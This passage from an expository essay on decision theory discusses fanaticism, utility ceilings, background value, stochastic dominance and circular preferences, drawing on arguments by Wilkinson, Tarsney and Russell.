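A harder problem for a ceiling is that the agent's choices can depend on events it can't affect. Suppose the same agent applies its utility function to all the good lives in history, and must choose between adding 100 lives for certain and a 10 percent chance of adding 1,500. If there are no other lives, the agent prefers the sure option, which adds 0.091 to its utility, while the gamble adds 0.060. If ancient Egypt had 10,000 good lives, it prefers the gamble, which adds 0.00109, while the sure option adds 0.00082. The agent would therefore need to know how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt to decide which charity to support today.

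An agent could avoid this by ranking its options the same way for every known amount of background value. Wilkinson argues that uncertainty about the background still causes trouble. Suppose the agent prefers a sure gain of 1 to backing hypothesis 10 for any known background value. If its beliefs about the ancient Indus Valley have the Cauchy distribution described above, stochastic dominance requires it to back hypothesis 10. Yet it knows that years of research into the Indus Valley would lead it to prefer the sure gain, whatever they revealed. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

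Tarsney has a case in which unaffected events do seem relevant. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two starships. The ships rely on different theories of physics, which are equally likely to be true, and each ship works only if its theory is true. Under the first theory, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, while under the second we are probably alone. Both ships give humanity the same chance of survival, but it seems reasonable to build the one that works under the second theory, so that some civilisation is likely to survive whichever theory is true. This only partly answers Wilkinson, because the unaffected events in Tarsney's case are correlated with the success of the choice, and events in the Indus Valley are not.

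### Russell's assessment

Russell objects that fanatics have the same problem as the agent in the Indus Valley example. Wilkinson's argument assumes that if no possible answer to a question would make one option better than another, then that option isn't better overall. This assumption closely resembles the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which Lin violated with her St Petersburg tickets. A fanatic who respects stochastic dominance violates Wilkinson's assumption in much the same way. The assumption therefore rules out fanaticism, and Wilkinson's premises contradict one another.

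A weaker principle, which covers only questions with finitely many answers, is compatible with fanaticism and can even support it. Russell proves, using a few further assumptions, that an agent is fanatical about gains, losses or both if it follows this principle, respects stochastic dominance and ignores known background value. One of those assumptions, that the agent can compare certain simple gambles, is false under Tarsney's austere theory.

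Russell finds the same pattern in the idea that an agent can compare what happens nearby without considering what happens far away. This idea supports fanaticism if it applies only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but conflicts with stochastic dominance if it applies to all gambles, as the earlier example of St Petersburg games on two planets showed. A fanatic can keep the restricted principles, but the reasons for accepting them don't depend on how many outcomes a gamble has.

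One can keep both general principles by giving nearby and distant value separate ceilings and adding the two utilities. Then no improvement in a distant galaxy that is already near its ceiling can make up for a serious loss nearby. Russell thinks every consistent view is strange and doesn't choose among them.

### Permitting a range of attitudes

Someone who rejects fanaticism might want a rule that always ranks a large enough sure improvement above a small enough change in probability. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows that such a rule leads to circular preferences. For a short example, suppose there are four equally likely states, a change in probability of 1/4 or less is small enough, and a sure improvement of 1 unit is large enough.

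| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After step 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the baseline is 0, 4, 4, 4. Adding 1 in every state gives 1, 5, 5, 5, which is the row after step 1. Raising only state 1 from 0 to 4 gives the starting row, but that helps only in a state with probability 1/4. The agent therefore prefers the row after step 1 and takes the first step. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so the agent regards every row as better than the one before and ends up where it began.

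With a limit of 1 in a billion instead of 1/4, the circle would have about a billion steps. That would make it hard to exploit, but the preferences would still contradict one another. The agent must accept circular preferences, be indifferent between a sure outcome and a better one, or deny that every outcome can be improved.

If every outcome can be improved, a ceiling on utility doesn't give the agent the rule it wants either. Suppose utility is again x/(x + 1,000), and history will contain a billion lives if humanity soon dies out or a trillion if it survives. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent, adding 1,000 lives for certain raises expected utility by about 10^−14, while reducing the risk by 1 in 10 million raises it by about 10^−13. The agent therefore chooses the reduction in risk over the 1,000 lives, because a trillion lives are already so close to the ceiling that 1,000 more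 hardly matter.

The opposite requirement, that every rational agent must be fanatical, also has a problem. An agent with such preferences can value a St Petersburg ticket above every prize the ticket could pay, and so repeat Lin's mistake of paying to avoid a harmless offer. One could blame the infinite gamble instead of the agent, as Arntzenius and colleagues did in Eve's case, but it would still be odd if being rational forced an agent to choose a worse plan than it could have.

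Tarsney therefore takes the permissive position that a rational agent doesn't have to be fanatical, and doesn't have to put sure improvements ahead of every small change in probability. Its utility function may have a ceiling as high or low as it likes, and it may have no preference between a sure good and a long shot. If rationality required transitive preferences and a preference between every two options, Tarsney's argument about circular preferences would support a weak form of fanaticism.

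An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation by planning ahead. Suppose it has no preference between A and B, nor between B and a slightly worse version of A. Without a plan, it might swap A for B and then B for the worse version. If it gives up A, it should intend not to accept anything later that A dominates.

The agent should also avoid whole plans that another plan dominates. Suppose its bet in the running example yields a reward only after it stops moving between hypotheses. Moving forever is certain to bring nothing, while backing any one hypothesis gives some chance of a reward, so the agent should plan to stop somewhere. It may stop at hypothesis 1 or go on to hypothesis 40 billion and stay there. The permissive view rules out this endless descent but allows fixation, and an observer would have to know the agent's attitude to long shots to predict where it will stop.
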